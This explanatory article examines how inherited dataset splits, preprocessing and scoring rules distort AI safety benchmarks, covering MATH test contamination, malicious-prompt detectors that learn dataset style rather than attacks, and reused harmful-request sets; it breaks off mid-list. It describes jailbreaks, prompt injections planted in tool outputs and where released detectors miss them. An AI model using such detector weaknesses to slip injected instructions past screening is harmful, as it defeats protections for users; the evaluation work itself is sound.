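# Inherited dataset splits, preprocessing and scoring rules in AI safety benchmarks

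## What is an inherited convention, and when does it hide an assumption?

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare AI models. It consists of a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for scoring the answers. Some safety benchmarks measure how often a chatbot complies with dangerous requests, and others measure how well a filter catches attempts to manipulate a model. Benchmarks also help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies of benchmarking.

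An inherited convention is a choice about preparing data or scoring answers that a study takes from earlier work. Few teams build a test from scratch, so these conventions are common. They include splits (how a dataset is divided into parts for training, tuning and testing), preprocessing steps (changes to the data before a model reads them) and scoring rules (procedures that turn a model's output into a score). Reusing them is usually sensible, since two scores are comparable only when the same procedure produced both. But a convention hides an assumption when a reported score depends on it and the report neither states nor tests it.

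### From test item to score

The MATH dataset, a widely used test of mathematical reasoning, illustrates the steps, which are similar in safety benchmarks. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gathered 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Each problem is an item, and the choice of items determines what the score measures. Each item has a label, the reference that the marking procedure treats as correct. In MATH, the label is the final answer, which is enclosed in a typesetting command that draws a box around it. A safety benchmark might pair a message with the label "attack" or "harmless".

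Hendrycks and colleagues then assigned 7,500 problems to training and 5,000 to testing. Developers may adjust a model on the training part as much as they like. The test part should show how the model does on problems it was not trained on, so the split determines which problems count as "unseen". Many datasets also reserve a part for tuning settings, such as the threshold at which a filter raises an alarm.

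Preprocessing includes deleting duplicates and cutting long texts. In MATH, for example, the answers were written to fixed formatting rules (probabilities as simplified fractions, polynomials in decreasing degree) so that a program could compare them as character strings. Preprocessing determines which version of an item the model receives and which version of its label the scoring script uses.

The prompt format is the wording and layout around the item, including any worked examples that precede it. It can strongly affect a model's score, even though it looks incidental. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested five models on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using two common layouts. In the cloze layout, the model rates each possible answer as a continuation of the question.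 In the other, which comes from the knowledge benchmark MMLU, the prompt lists lettered options and the model picks a letter. Mixtral-8x7B rose from 56.7% with cloze prompts to 81.3% with lettered options, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing among four options would score.

The model's output depends on settings too, including the maximum answer length and the sampling temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on many copies of the MATH test problems. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily exposed models by a factor of up to 40.

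The scoring rule then marks each answer. For MATH, the rule is an answer extractor, a program that finds the boxed expression, ignores spaces, treats equivalents such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, and compares the result with the label. Safety benchmarks rarely have one right answer to extract. Some use a phrase list, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains wording such as "I cannot help with that". Others use a judge, a model that grades another model's output. Researchers use these marks to compute the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the scoring rule counts the model as having complied. Because the rule is part of this definition, readers need to know the rule to interpret the rate.

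Even the averaging involves a choice. MMLU has questions in 57 subjects, and Biderman and colleagues report that the average over all questions differs by several percentage points from the average of the 57 subject scores. Papers often don't state which method they used. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or solely on the share of pass/fail outcomes, which gives a mildly insulting reply the same weight as a usable poison recipe.

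### How later studies take the steps over

The simplest way to inherit a convention is to copy code. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, reused the official MATH preprocessing code and matched the official evaluation code. It reports one change, an extra separator before the first worked example. Readers can see what the study reused and what it changed, so this inheritance hides nothing. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI also started from the original normalization code when they built a grader for MATH answers in 2023. They added a check for algebraic equality and warned that the grader would still sometimes reject correct answers.

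An evaluation harness is shared software that loads benchmarks, prompts models and computes scores, so it passes on many conventions at once. Biderman and colleagues develop a popular one, the LM Evaluation Harness, and give each task a default configuration that reflects what they regard as best practice. A user who changes nothing inherits the prompt, the method for extracting answers and the way scores are averaged. The same team compares a benchmark's history to a game of telephone, because each group that rewrites the test for new models or software can lose or alter a detail.

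Defaults can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues ran the harness's MATH task on the dataset's own reference solutions, which ought to score 100%, and got about 70%. A preprocessing step had stripped the `\boxed{}` command from each reference answer, but the scoring tool, Math Verify, needed it to find the expression. Without it, the tool parsed some answers as empty and marked correct solutions wrong. Stripping the command is harmless when a script compares strings, but the preprocessing had not been updated when the scoring rule changed. The harness's developers released a fix in August 2025. Math Verify scores on MATH from earlier versions may understate what the models could do, and readers can't tell this from a published score.

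### What makes an assumption hidden

Suppose a team sends a chatbot 100 harmful requests and stores the answers. Seventy contain a refusal phrase and 30 do not. A reviewer reads all the answers and finds harmful content in 12 of the 30 and in none of the 70. In the other 18, the model misunderstood the request or gave advice too vague to use. A study that inherits a list of refusal phrases counts all 30 as successful attacks and reports an attack success rate of 30%, while a study that inherits a rule about harmful content reports 12%. Both rates come from the same answers, and each is correct under its own rule.

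The assumption is that any answer without a refusal phrase complied with the request. If the first study prints its phrase list, readers know what the 30% counts. If it also has someone read a sample of the answers, readers learn that most of the apparent successes gave no harmful help. Reading a sample is the stronger remedy, because the phrase list alone doesn't show how often it misclassifies answers. If the study prints only "attack success rate: 30%", most readers will conclude that the model gave harmful help 30 times, which is two and a half times the true number.

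An inherited convention differs from a wrong label, which is an error in a particular item, such as a false reference answer or a harmless message labeled "attack". But an inherited convention can produce many wrong labels at once. Suppose the first study publishes its stored answers and labels the 30 without a refusal phrase "complied". Another team then trains a harm detector on those labels. Eighteen of the 30 are wrong for this new purpose, even though nobody misread any of the answers.

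A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing even when every label is correct and every step is documented. Yu and colleagues argue that refusal rates, keyword matches and attack success differ significantly from real-world harm, and that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. Fuller documentation would not settle this dispute, because it is about what to measure. Inheritance contributes to the problem when a rule is reused for a purpose it no longer fits. For example, a list of refusal phrases is a reasonable way to estimate how often a model explicitly declines, but a later study may copy the list and present the result as a measure of danger.

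Finally, contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. It exists whether or not a paper discloses it, and a paper that does disclose it hides nothing. The familiar cause is that developers accidentally collect test items when they gather training text from the web. An inherited split can also cause contamination, as it did with MATH.

### How MATH test problems became training data

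In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues studied reward models that grade each step of a solution. They moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into its training set of 7,500 to reduce the risk of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training problems and does worse on others. That left 12,000 problems for training and 500, drawn uniformly at random, for testing. They described the split as nonstandard when they released PRM800K, their dataset of 800,000 human judgments on individual solution steps.

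Their best model solved 78% of the 500 problems. The changed split does not undermine that result, since the two new parts share no problems, but the smaller test makes it less precise. The 95% margin of sampling error around 78% is about 3.6 percentage points either way with 500 problems, compared with about 1.1 with 5,000.

The 500 problems became a standard test under the name MATH-500. It is now nearly solved. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists a score of 99.4% for GPT-5, a 2025 model. Researchers still use MATH-500, so two versions of the MATH split remain in circulation, and their training and test sets can be paired in four ways.

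| Training part | Test part | Test problems that are also in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 7,500 | Original, 5,000 | 0 |
| Original, 7,500 | MATH-500 | 0 |
| Changed, 12,000 | MATH-500 | 0 |
| Changed, 12,000 | Original, 5,000 | 4,500 (90%) |

Only the last pairing causes a problem, but a careful team could still end up with it. Researchers who want to train a model on MATH might find a file of 12,000 problems named "train". One such copy is on Hugging Face, where the user zzy1123 uploaded the changed split as "train" and "test", with a link to the OpenAI release as the only explanation. If the researchers train their model on all 12,000 problems and solutions, then test it on the 5,000 problems in the original "test" split, it will have already trained on nine in ten of the test problems. Their paper would report training on the MATH training set and evaluation on the MATH test set.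 Both names match the files, so a reviewer would have no obvious reason to object.

Because the model has trained on 90% of the test problems, the reported accuracy is 0.9 times its accuracy on those problems plus 0.1 times its accuracy on the other 500. The reported accuracy therefore overstates performance on new problems by 0.9 times the difference between the two accuracies.

The size of the gap is harder to estimate. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), which audited tests that use microscope images of tissue, found one model 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate on leaked items than on clean ones. A gap of that size would inflate the MATH score by roughly 3 to 7 points. That estimate may not apply to MATH, because algebra differs greatly from medical images and the effect depends heavily on how many times the test items appear in the training data.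 In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, models trained on up to ten copies of the MATH test set scored close to models trained on none, while about 100 copies raised scores to the maximum. The advantage disappeared when the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, so the models had memorized solutions rather than become better at mathematics. These models were tiny, with at most 344 million parameters, and the test problems were in their initial training data, so the results can't precisely predict the effect of fine-tuning a large model on the 12,000 problems.

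A model used to score reasoning may also have trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how well one model can continue another's half-finished solution. They tested on all 5,000 original test problems and scored the reasoning with a reward model that they describe as fine-tuned on PRM800K. PRM800K's training problems include the 4,500 that Lightman's team moved from the test set to the training set, so the reward model had probably trained on solutions to many of the test problems. This is an inference from the overlap between the two datasets. The overlap would not affect the accuracy figures, which come from comparison with the reference answers, but it could make the step-by-step scores too high or too low.

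Filtering can prevent overlap between training and test data. For *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of how well models find errors in solutions, researchers trained a reward model on PRM800K only after removing every sample whose problem also appears in ProcessBench. This filter covers only ProcessBench, so anyone who evaluates the same reward model on the full MATH test set has to check for overlap again.

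Several recent papers handle the changed split correctly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) states that 4,500 original test problems are in the training data and reports results only on the other 500. Other papers describe the split inaccurately. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) pairs the right training and test sets but refers to an original "Math-500 training set" of 7,500 problems, although MATH-500 began as a test set and the 7,500 belong to MATH. *MARO* (2026) describes the 500 as "high-difficulty" problems, although Lightman's team drew them at random. Neither error changes a score, but a reader who believes the second will take a result on MATH-500 as evidence about unusually hard problems.

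*Moxia* (2026), which presents a rule-based solver for mathematics problems, made a more consequential error and later corrected it. The solver's designers built it against the full MATH test split of 5,000 problems, and it answered 95.2% of MATH-500 correctly. Earlier versions of the paper called MATH-500 "held out" and treated the small difference between the solver's scores on the two sets as evidence that its methods generalize. The current version withdraws the claim because all 500 problems are among the 5,000, so the agreement between the scores is not evidence about unseen problems.

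## Does a test split from the same sources show that a safety detector works?

Studies of malicious-prompt detectors have found that a split can mislead even when it has none of the overlap seen in the MATH files. These detectors are classifiers that screen text before it reaches a chatbot or agent and block whatever they score as an attack. Attacks include plain harmful requests; jailbreaks, which use role-play or similar framing to get around a model's safety training; and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model should treat as data, such as an email or a web page.

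Developers commonly pool public datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, train a detector on part of the pool and test it on the rest. This is a same-source split, because the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Some datasets come with an official split that later studies adopt. Otherwise, developers usually divide the pool at random. Using the test score to predict real-world performance assumes that a detector that correctly classifies new prompts from these datasets will also correctly classify prompts from elsewhere.

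### How a detector can learn the dataset instead of the attack

Prompts from one dataset tend to share a format and style. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compiles 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, consist of attempts to extract a password, and every prompt in them includes the same system message telling the model to guard it. A detector that recognizes this message can correctly flag all of these prompts without examining the extraction attempts.

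The shortcut is easiest when a dataset has only one label, because identifying the source is then enough to get the label right. Fomin merged the tiny Gandalf set into Mosscap for most tests, which left 17 datasets. Eleven of these had only one label, with six entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. The other six contained both kinds of prompt.

Some training sets consist of just two such datasets. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) trained a fast prompt filter on 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as length or phrasing, could help the filter separate them, even if it had nothing to do with harm. The filter could then use the same differences to score well on a test with more prompts from those collections. The paper also tested the filter on attacks from three collections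 kept out of training, which is a better check.

Cross-validation does not solve the problem. In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. If the division is random, every part contains prompts from every sizable dataset, so the procedure amounts to five same-source splits. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated a commercial detector this way on 16 public datasets and reported a headline F1 score of 97.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They also tested the detector on datasets left out of training, but only as a diagnostic. In that test, the detector scored far below its average on one dataset with an unusual role-playing structure.

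### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation takes away the reward for recognizing a source. Suppose there are K datasets, D₁ to D_K. For each dataset Dᵢ, a researcher trains a detector f₋ᵢ on all the others, then computes a metric M, such as accuracy, on Dᵢ alone:

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ), for i = 1, …, K

The result is K scores from K separately trained detectors. Researchers can report the scores individually, average them, or pool all the predictions and compute one score. The method was already established in research on domain generalization, which studies how models perform on new kinds of data. Fomin applied it to prompt attacks.

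An invented example shows how far results on the two kinds of test can differ. One dataset has 100 harmless office emails that all begin "Subject:", and another has 100 malicious role-play prompts that all begin "Imagine". A third has 100 customer-support chats, of which 50 are harmless and 50 contain an attack that uses one stock phrase. The phrase also occurs in 10 of the role-play prompts. A detector trained on part of each dataset learns to pass "Subject:" and to flag "Imagine" and the stock phrase. It passes anything that has none of these signs. It scores 100% on the remaining prompts from the same three datasets.

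| Dataset left out | What the detector learns from the other two | Correct on the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Office emails | Flag "Imagine"; flag the stock phrase | 100 of 100 |
| Role-play prompts | Pass "Subject:"; flag the stock phrase | 10 of 100 |
| Support chats | Pass "Subject:"; flag "Imagine" | 50 of 100 |

Leave-one-dataset-out accuracy is 160 out of 300, or 53%. The perfect result on emails doesn't show that the detector works, because it labels anything it doesn't recognize as harmless. On an entirely harmless dataset, accuracy is 100% minus the false-positive rate, and on an entirely malicious one it is the share of attacks caught. A detector that flagged everything would score 0% on the harmless dataset and 100% on the malicious one, so either result means little without the other.

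### How much the score falls

Fomin's detectors were linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt). The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn, so the share of malicious–harmless pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models from three families, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower when datasets were left out.

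Six of the datasets have official test splits, so Fomin could compare the score a study would normally report with the score when the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy on official test split | Accuracy with dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
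| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, so small gaps between them mean little. The deepset test split has only 116 prompts, so a gap of 2.5 points is about three prompts. But accuracy on SafeGuard barely dropped, while accuracy on jayavibhav fell most of the way to the 50% expected from guessing, and the official test scores did not predict this difference. Results also depended on the underlying model. When InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool responses, was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

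AUC requires both malicious and harmless prompts, so Fomin could not compute it separately for the eleven single-label datasets and instead pooled the scores from all the probes. A score of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.3 from another, and such mismatches lower the pooled AUC even if every probe ranks its own test prompts well. The best alarm threshold did vary between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. But mismatched scores can't explain all of the poor performance. In the six mixed datasets, where a single probe produces all of a dataset's scores, AUC ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code.

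Other kinds of detector also do worse on data from new sources. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, fine-tuned text classifiers on 694 prompts from three datasets. One classifier, based on the language model DeBERTa, had an AUC of 0.986 on further prompts from those datasets, but 0.854 on a mix of harmful requests from HarmBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, two sources it was not trained on. The share of attacks it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 74% to 34%. The 74% is a rough figure, because the same-source test had only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allowed no false positives.

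A detector can score well on a carefully made test split and still raise many false alarms on prompts from other sources. For *PIDS-Bench* (2026), Shire and Kim kept all paraphrases of a prompt on the same side of the split, so that a detector could not score well by remembering near-copies. One detector reached an F1 above 0.98 on the test split but flagged about a third of 872 harmless prompts on security topics from outside collections. Those prompts were meant to provoke false alarms, so the result does not estimate the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic. Shire and Kim then added harmless look-alikes to the training data, which nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in the same way. Most of the false alarms on prompts from outside collections remained, and a test using only their own look-alikes would have missed them.

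### Can the dataset signal be removed?

Fomin checked whether the datasets were distinguishable by training a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. A version that used the raw activations was right 89.1% of the time. The activations therefore contained information about the source, but this alone doesn't prove that the attack detectors used it.

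Fomin therefore measured how much each feature's role depended on particular datasets. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a detector trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is the smallest fraction of its weight that survives any one omission:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full detector, 1.9 when dataset A is left out and 0.1 when dataset B is left out. Its retention is 0.1/2.0, or 0.05, so nearly all of its influence came from dataset B. A retention near 1 means the weight hardly depends on any single dataset, and a negative retention means that leaving out a dataset made the feature count toward the opposite label.

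Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B and 22 in Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the count falls to 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 28 with a cutoff of 0.7. Some of these features may be legitimate. If only one dataset contains a certain attack, a feature that correctly identifies the attack will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. When Fomin deleted all 14 Llama shortcuts, average AUC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points. Other features seem to have carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

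Seven attempted fixes did little, changing the overall leave-one-dataset-out result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. One was adversarial training, which penalizes a detector's internal representation if a second network can use it to tell the datasets apart. Four others reweighted or rebalanced the training data. The sixth zeroed the shortcut features in Gemma, and the seventh removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the dataset. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so a better-tuned version of one might do more.

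Removing the 16 directions had the worst overall result of the seven but is the most informative. It raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, by 21.4 points and cut accuracy on InjecAgent by 34.4 points. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The signals that identify a dataset therefore overlap with the signals that identify an attack. This overlap is expected when a single dataset supplies most of the examples of an attack, because a detector trained on them has little basis for separating the attack from the dataset's style.

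### What the probes respond to

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested which features of a prompt set off a probe. They first paired one malicious dataset with one harmless dataset, and the probe's accuracy on held-back prompts from the same pair was consistently above 98%. A much cruder classifier that only counts words and short word sequences exceeded 95% in most pairings. Since the cruder classifier did nearly as well, high accuracy on this test is weak evidence that a probe has learned what makes a request harmful.

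Next they used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous content of each malicious prompt with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. A detector that responds to harm should classify these cleaned prompts as safe. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B did so for only 20.6% of the cleaned prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts so that they no longer followed the dataset's usual instruction pattern, the probe classified 96.0% as safe.

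The team concluded that the probes had learned patterns of instruction. Part of the recovery may have occurred because rephrasing also made the sentences more natural. The cleaning procedure had asked for harmless words that sound or look like the dangerous ones, which can produce odd sentences. But the probes also reacted to individual words. On XSTest, they flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe questions, which contain alarming words (such as how to "kill" a Python process).

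Three of the underlying models did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful, answering correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. The probes failed because of what they had extracted from the models, and a same-source test could not reveal this because both parts of the split contained the superficial patterns.

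### Released detectors inside an agent

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released detectors on the kind of text they would screen in an AI agent. When an agent calls a tool, such as a calendar search, the detector checks the text that the tool returns before the agent reads it. A false alarm can stop the user's task.

Liu needed tool outputs with reliable labels to measure both kinds of error. AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates tasks such as banking and travel booking, includes the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu first ran these calls without a language model and with no attacks in the environment, so every output was harmless. Liu then planted the benchmark's attacks in the environment, ran the same calls again, and labeled each output injected if it had changed and harmless if it had not. Searching for the attack text would have missed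 some injected outputs, because AgentDojo can insert line breaks into long text when it formats an output. The main AgentDojo test had 585 harmless and 432 injected outputs.

The second agent benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service and has no built-in attacks. Liu put attack instructions from InjecAgent into product names, which a seller could write on a real marketplace. Liu then labeled the outputs using the same comparison, which gave 1,533 harmless and 584 injected outputs. The third test was BIPIA.

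For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's alarm threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts, then counted the injections it caught. The limit is low because agents read far more harmless outputs than malicious ones, and several outputs may contribute to one task. At its default threshold, the detector PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. One flagged output only confirmed that a password had been updated.

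| Detector | Caught on BIPIA | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

A team that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Across all fifteen, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.01, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that often flagged harmless outputs on AgentDojo also tended to do so on τ-bench, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

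These detection rates are optimistic in one respect, because Liu chose a new threshold for each benchmark using the same outputs on which the detectors were then tested. Anyone deploying a detector has to choose the threshold in advance. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three released detectors at a 1% false-positive rate on one dataset of direct prompts and kept them fixed for other datasets. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the dataset.

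### What the training data explained

Liu then examined the detectors' training data, but only two of the fifteen had published enough information for an audit. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs (whole emails, tables and code answers, some with attacks inserted). BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and none of the test-half attacks appeared in PIGuard's training data. The 95.1% in the table comes from the test half alone. When Liu included both halves, the figure rose only to 97.9%.

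PIGuard's high score came from a clean split, with no test attacks in the training data. But the training and test attacks come from the same source, and BIPIA inserts both into the same kinds of document, so the test material resembles what the detector was trained on.

PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short standalone prompts. In the τ-bench test, Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with the other nine, so having seen the attack text gave no visible advantage when the surrounding text had a new form. With only nine unfamiliar attacks, the comparison can't rule out a small benefit. Liu also searched only for exact copies, so PIGuard may have trained on paraphrases of some of the nine.

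Horizon-Labs led both agent tests, although Liu found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks in the parts of its training data that contain injections. Those parts consist of documents and tool responses with planted instructions, so they resemble the agent tests in form. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles that of their training inputs.

The results for Prismor and Prompt Guard 2 complicate this conclusion, because both caught about 70% of AgentDojo's injections although neither has any documented training on agent data. Liu's explanation for Prismor is that AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, much like the direct prompts Prismor trained on, while the attacks in the other two tests do not. This is plausible, but if it is right, the wording of an attack matters as well as the text around it. The evidence supports the broader claim that detectors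 do best on inputs that resemble their training data, but it doesn't establish which kind of resemblance matters most.

### Is leaving out a whole dataset too harsh?

A defender of same-source splits could object that a dataset left out of training may contain a new kind of attack as well as come from a new source. If a detector was not trained on any injections in tool responses, its failure to recognize one might only show that it needs more varied training data.

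Enron is a simple test of this objection because it contains only ordinary office emails and no attacks. Leaving it out of the training data can't introduce an unfamiliar kind of attack, yet accuracy still fell from 99.2% to 82.6%. A likely reason is that much of the remaining email in the training data came from LLMail, which is entirely malicious, and BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. Without Enron, the detector may have learned to treat the email format itself as a sign of an attack.

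Fomin also compared leaving out one dataset with leaving out every dataset in the same category. If scores fell mainly because the kind of attack was unfamiliar, keeping the related datasets in training should help considerably. Doing so raised accuracy from 44.6% to 71.1% for plain harmful requests, but only from 69.8% to 70.8% for jailbreaks and from 61.6% to 62.3% for injections hidden in documents or tool responses. The objection is therefore partly right, since training on the same kind of attack can matter a great deal. But leave-one-dataset-out evaluation often keeps similar attacks in training, and scores still fell.

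The categories are broad, so a defender could object that they combine attacks that may require different training to detect. For example, an instruction hidden in an email and one hidden in a tool response count as the same category. This objection is weaker for plain harmful requests. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on harmful questions from one dataset, BeaverTailsEval, scored 99.5% on the same source but caught 41.7% of the requests in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. The topics and phrasing differ between these collections, but all three consist mainly of requests for harmful help.

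More varied training appears to help. Fomin's probe on the same model, trained on 16 datasets other than AdvBench, caught 90.8% of AdvBench. This is only a rough comparison because the two studies used different classifiers. Even with Fomin's broader training mix, the detection rate on HarmBench was only 42.8%.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed some risk topics from the training part of one dataset, WildGuardMix, and found that the detector still generalized to prompts on those topics. A failure on them would have helped the defender's case. A new topic is a smaller change than a new kind of attack, but the result fits the view that a change of source causes much of the difficulty.

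Leave-one-dataset-out scores are not a direct forecast of performance in use, because they depend on which datasets a researcher includes. If the datasets resemble one another or share copied prompts, the test will be too easy. If they look nothing like the text a deployed detector will receive, it may be too hard. A same-source split can be the better choice when the data come from the deployment itself, as when a company trains and tests a detector on labeled samples of its own traffic and expects that traffic to stay much the same. For a detector meant to screen an agent's tool outputs, the closest equivalent is Liu's approach of testing on the outputs of that agent's own tools.

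## What happens when harmful-request prompts are copied from benchmark to benchmark?

Sets of harmful requests often include items copied from earlier sets. When they do, leaving one out of training doesn't test a detector on an entirely new source. The copied requests also keep any defects they had, and two tests with different names may contain some of the same items.

Researchers use these sets to test chatbots as well as detectors, and send each request either on its own or inside a jailbreak. AdvBench, one of the most widely used sets, contains 520 requests written by a language model. Andy Zou and colleagues released it in 2023 together with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text to add to a request so that a model will comply.

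### Where AdvBench's requests went

Two benchmarks from 2024 were designed to improve on sets like AdvBench, and both reused part of it. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) combined new requests with a selection from seven earlier sources, including AdvBench. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) took some requests from AdvBench and others from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition whose requests later became part of HarmBench.

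| Set | Requests | From AdvBench | From other earlier sources | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | – | – | 520 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 25 (8%) | 67 (21%) | 221 (71%) |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 18 (18%) | 27 (27%) | 55 (55%) |

JailbreakBench labels each request with its source, so Chao and colleagues could compare results on old and new requests. They ran four attacks against each of four models. The attack succeeded at least once in 12 of the 16 pairings, and in 10 of those the success rate was higher on the AdvBench requests than on the new ones. For example, PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, succeeded against the model Vicuna on 83% of the AdvBench requests and 58% of the new ones.

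Chao and colleagues describe the rates as relatively consistent and attribute the lower ones to differences in topic. The new requests cover some subjects that older sets neglected, such as government decision-making. The individual gaps are also imprecise, since each of the 18 AdvBench requests changes the rate by 5.6 percentage points. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that an attack succeeds as often on harmful requests in general as it does on AdvBench.

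### Defects in the requests

The best-documented problem is repetition. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests in AdvBench for instructions on making a bomb. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared AdvBench's requests with one another using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. They found that over 45% of the requests have a near-copy in the set at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% do at 0.99. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school math problems.

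Repetition gives some topics extra weight. A model that learns to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse all 24, which could lower its attack success rate by 4.6 percentage points. Learning to refuse a request that appears only once would lower it by 0.2 points. Any average over the full set therefore counts bomb-making 24 times as much as a danger that appears once, although nobody chose that weighting.

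Other requests are badly posed or impossible to fulfill. AdvBench includes a request for a plan for an eco-terrorism attack that would damage the environment, although eco-terrorists claim to act to protect it. Souly and colleagues found worse examples in other sets. In one, the user asks whether they have cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists none. Another is a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a public model should not have. Chao and colleagues also report that many existing sets contain duplicates and impossible requests.

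An impossible request can't show whether a model would give dangerous help. It can still raise the attack success rate if the scoring rule only checks for a refusal, because a made-up answer then counts as a successful attack.

Some requests are not harmful everywhere. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some jurisdictions. MaliciousInstruct, another set from 2023, includes a request for ideas for using marijuana edibles, which Souly and colleagues found that GPT-4 readily answered. The benchmark counts that answer as a safety failure even if the developer chose to allow it. If a researcher adds a jailbreak to the same request, the answer counts as a success for the jailbreak, even though the model would have answered without it.

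StrongREJECT addresses this problem by covering only behavior that five AI companies all prohibit in their usage policies. Its makers also filtered the requests they took from earlier sets:

1. They removed categories that models almost always answer, such as lobbying.
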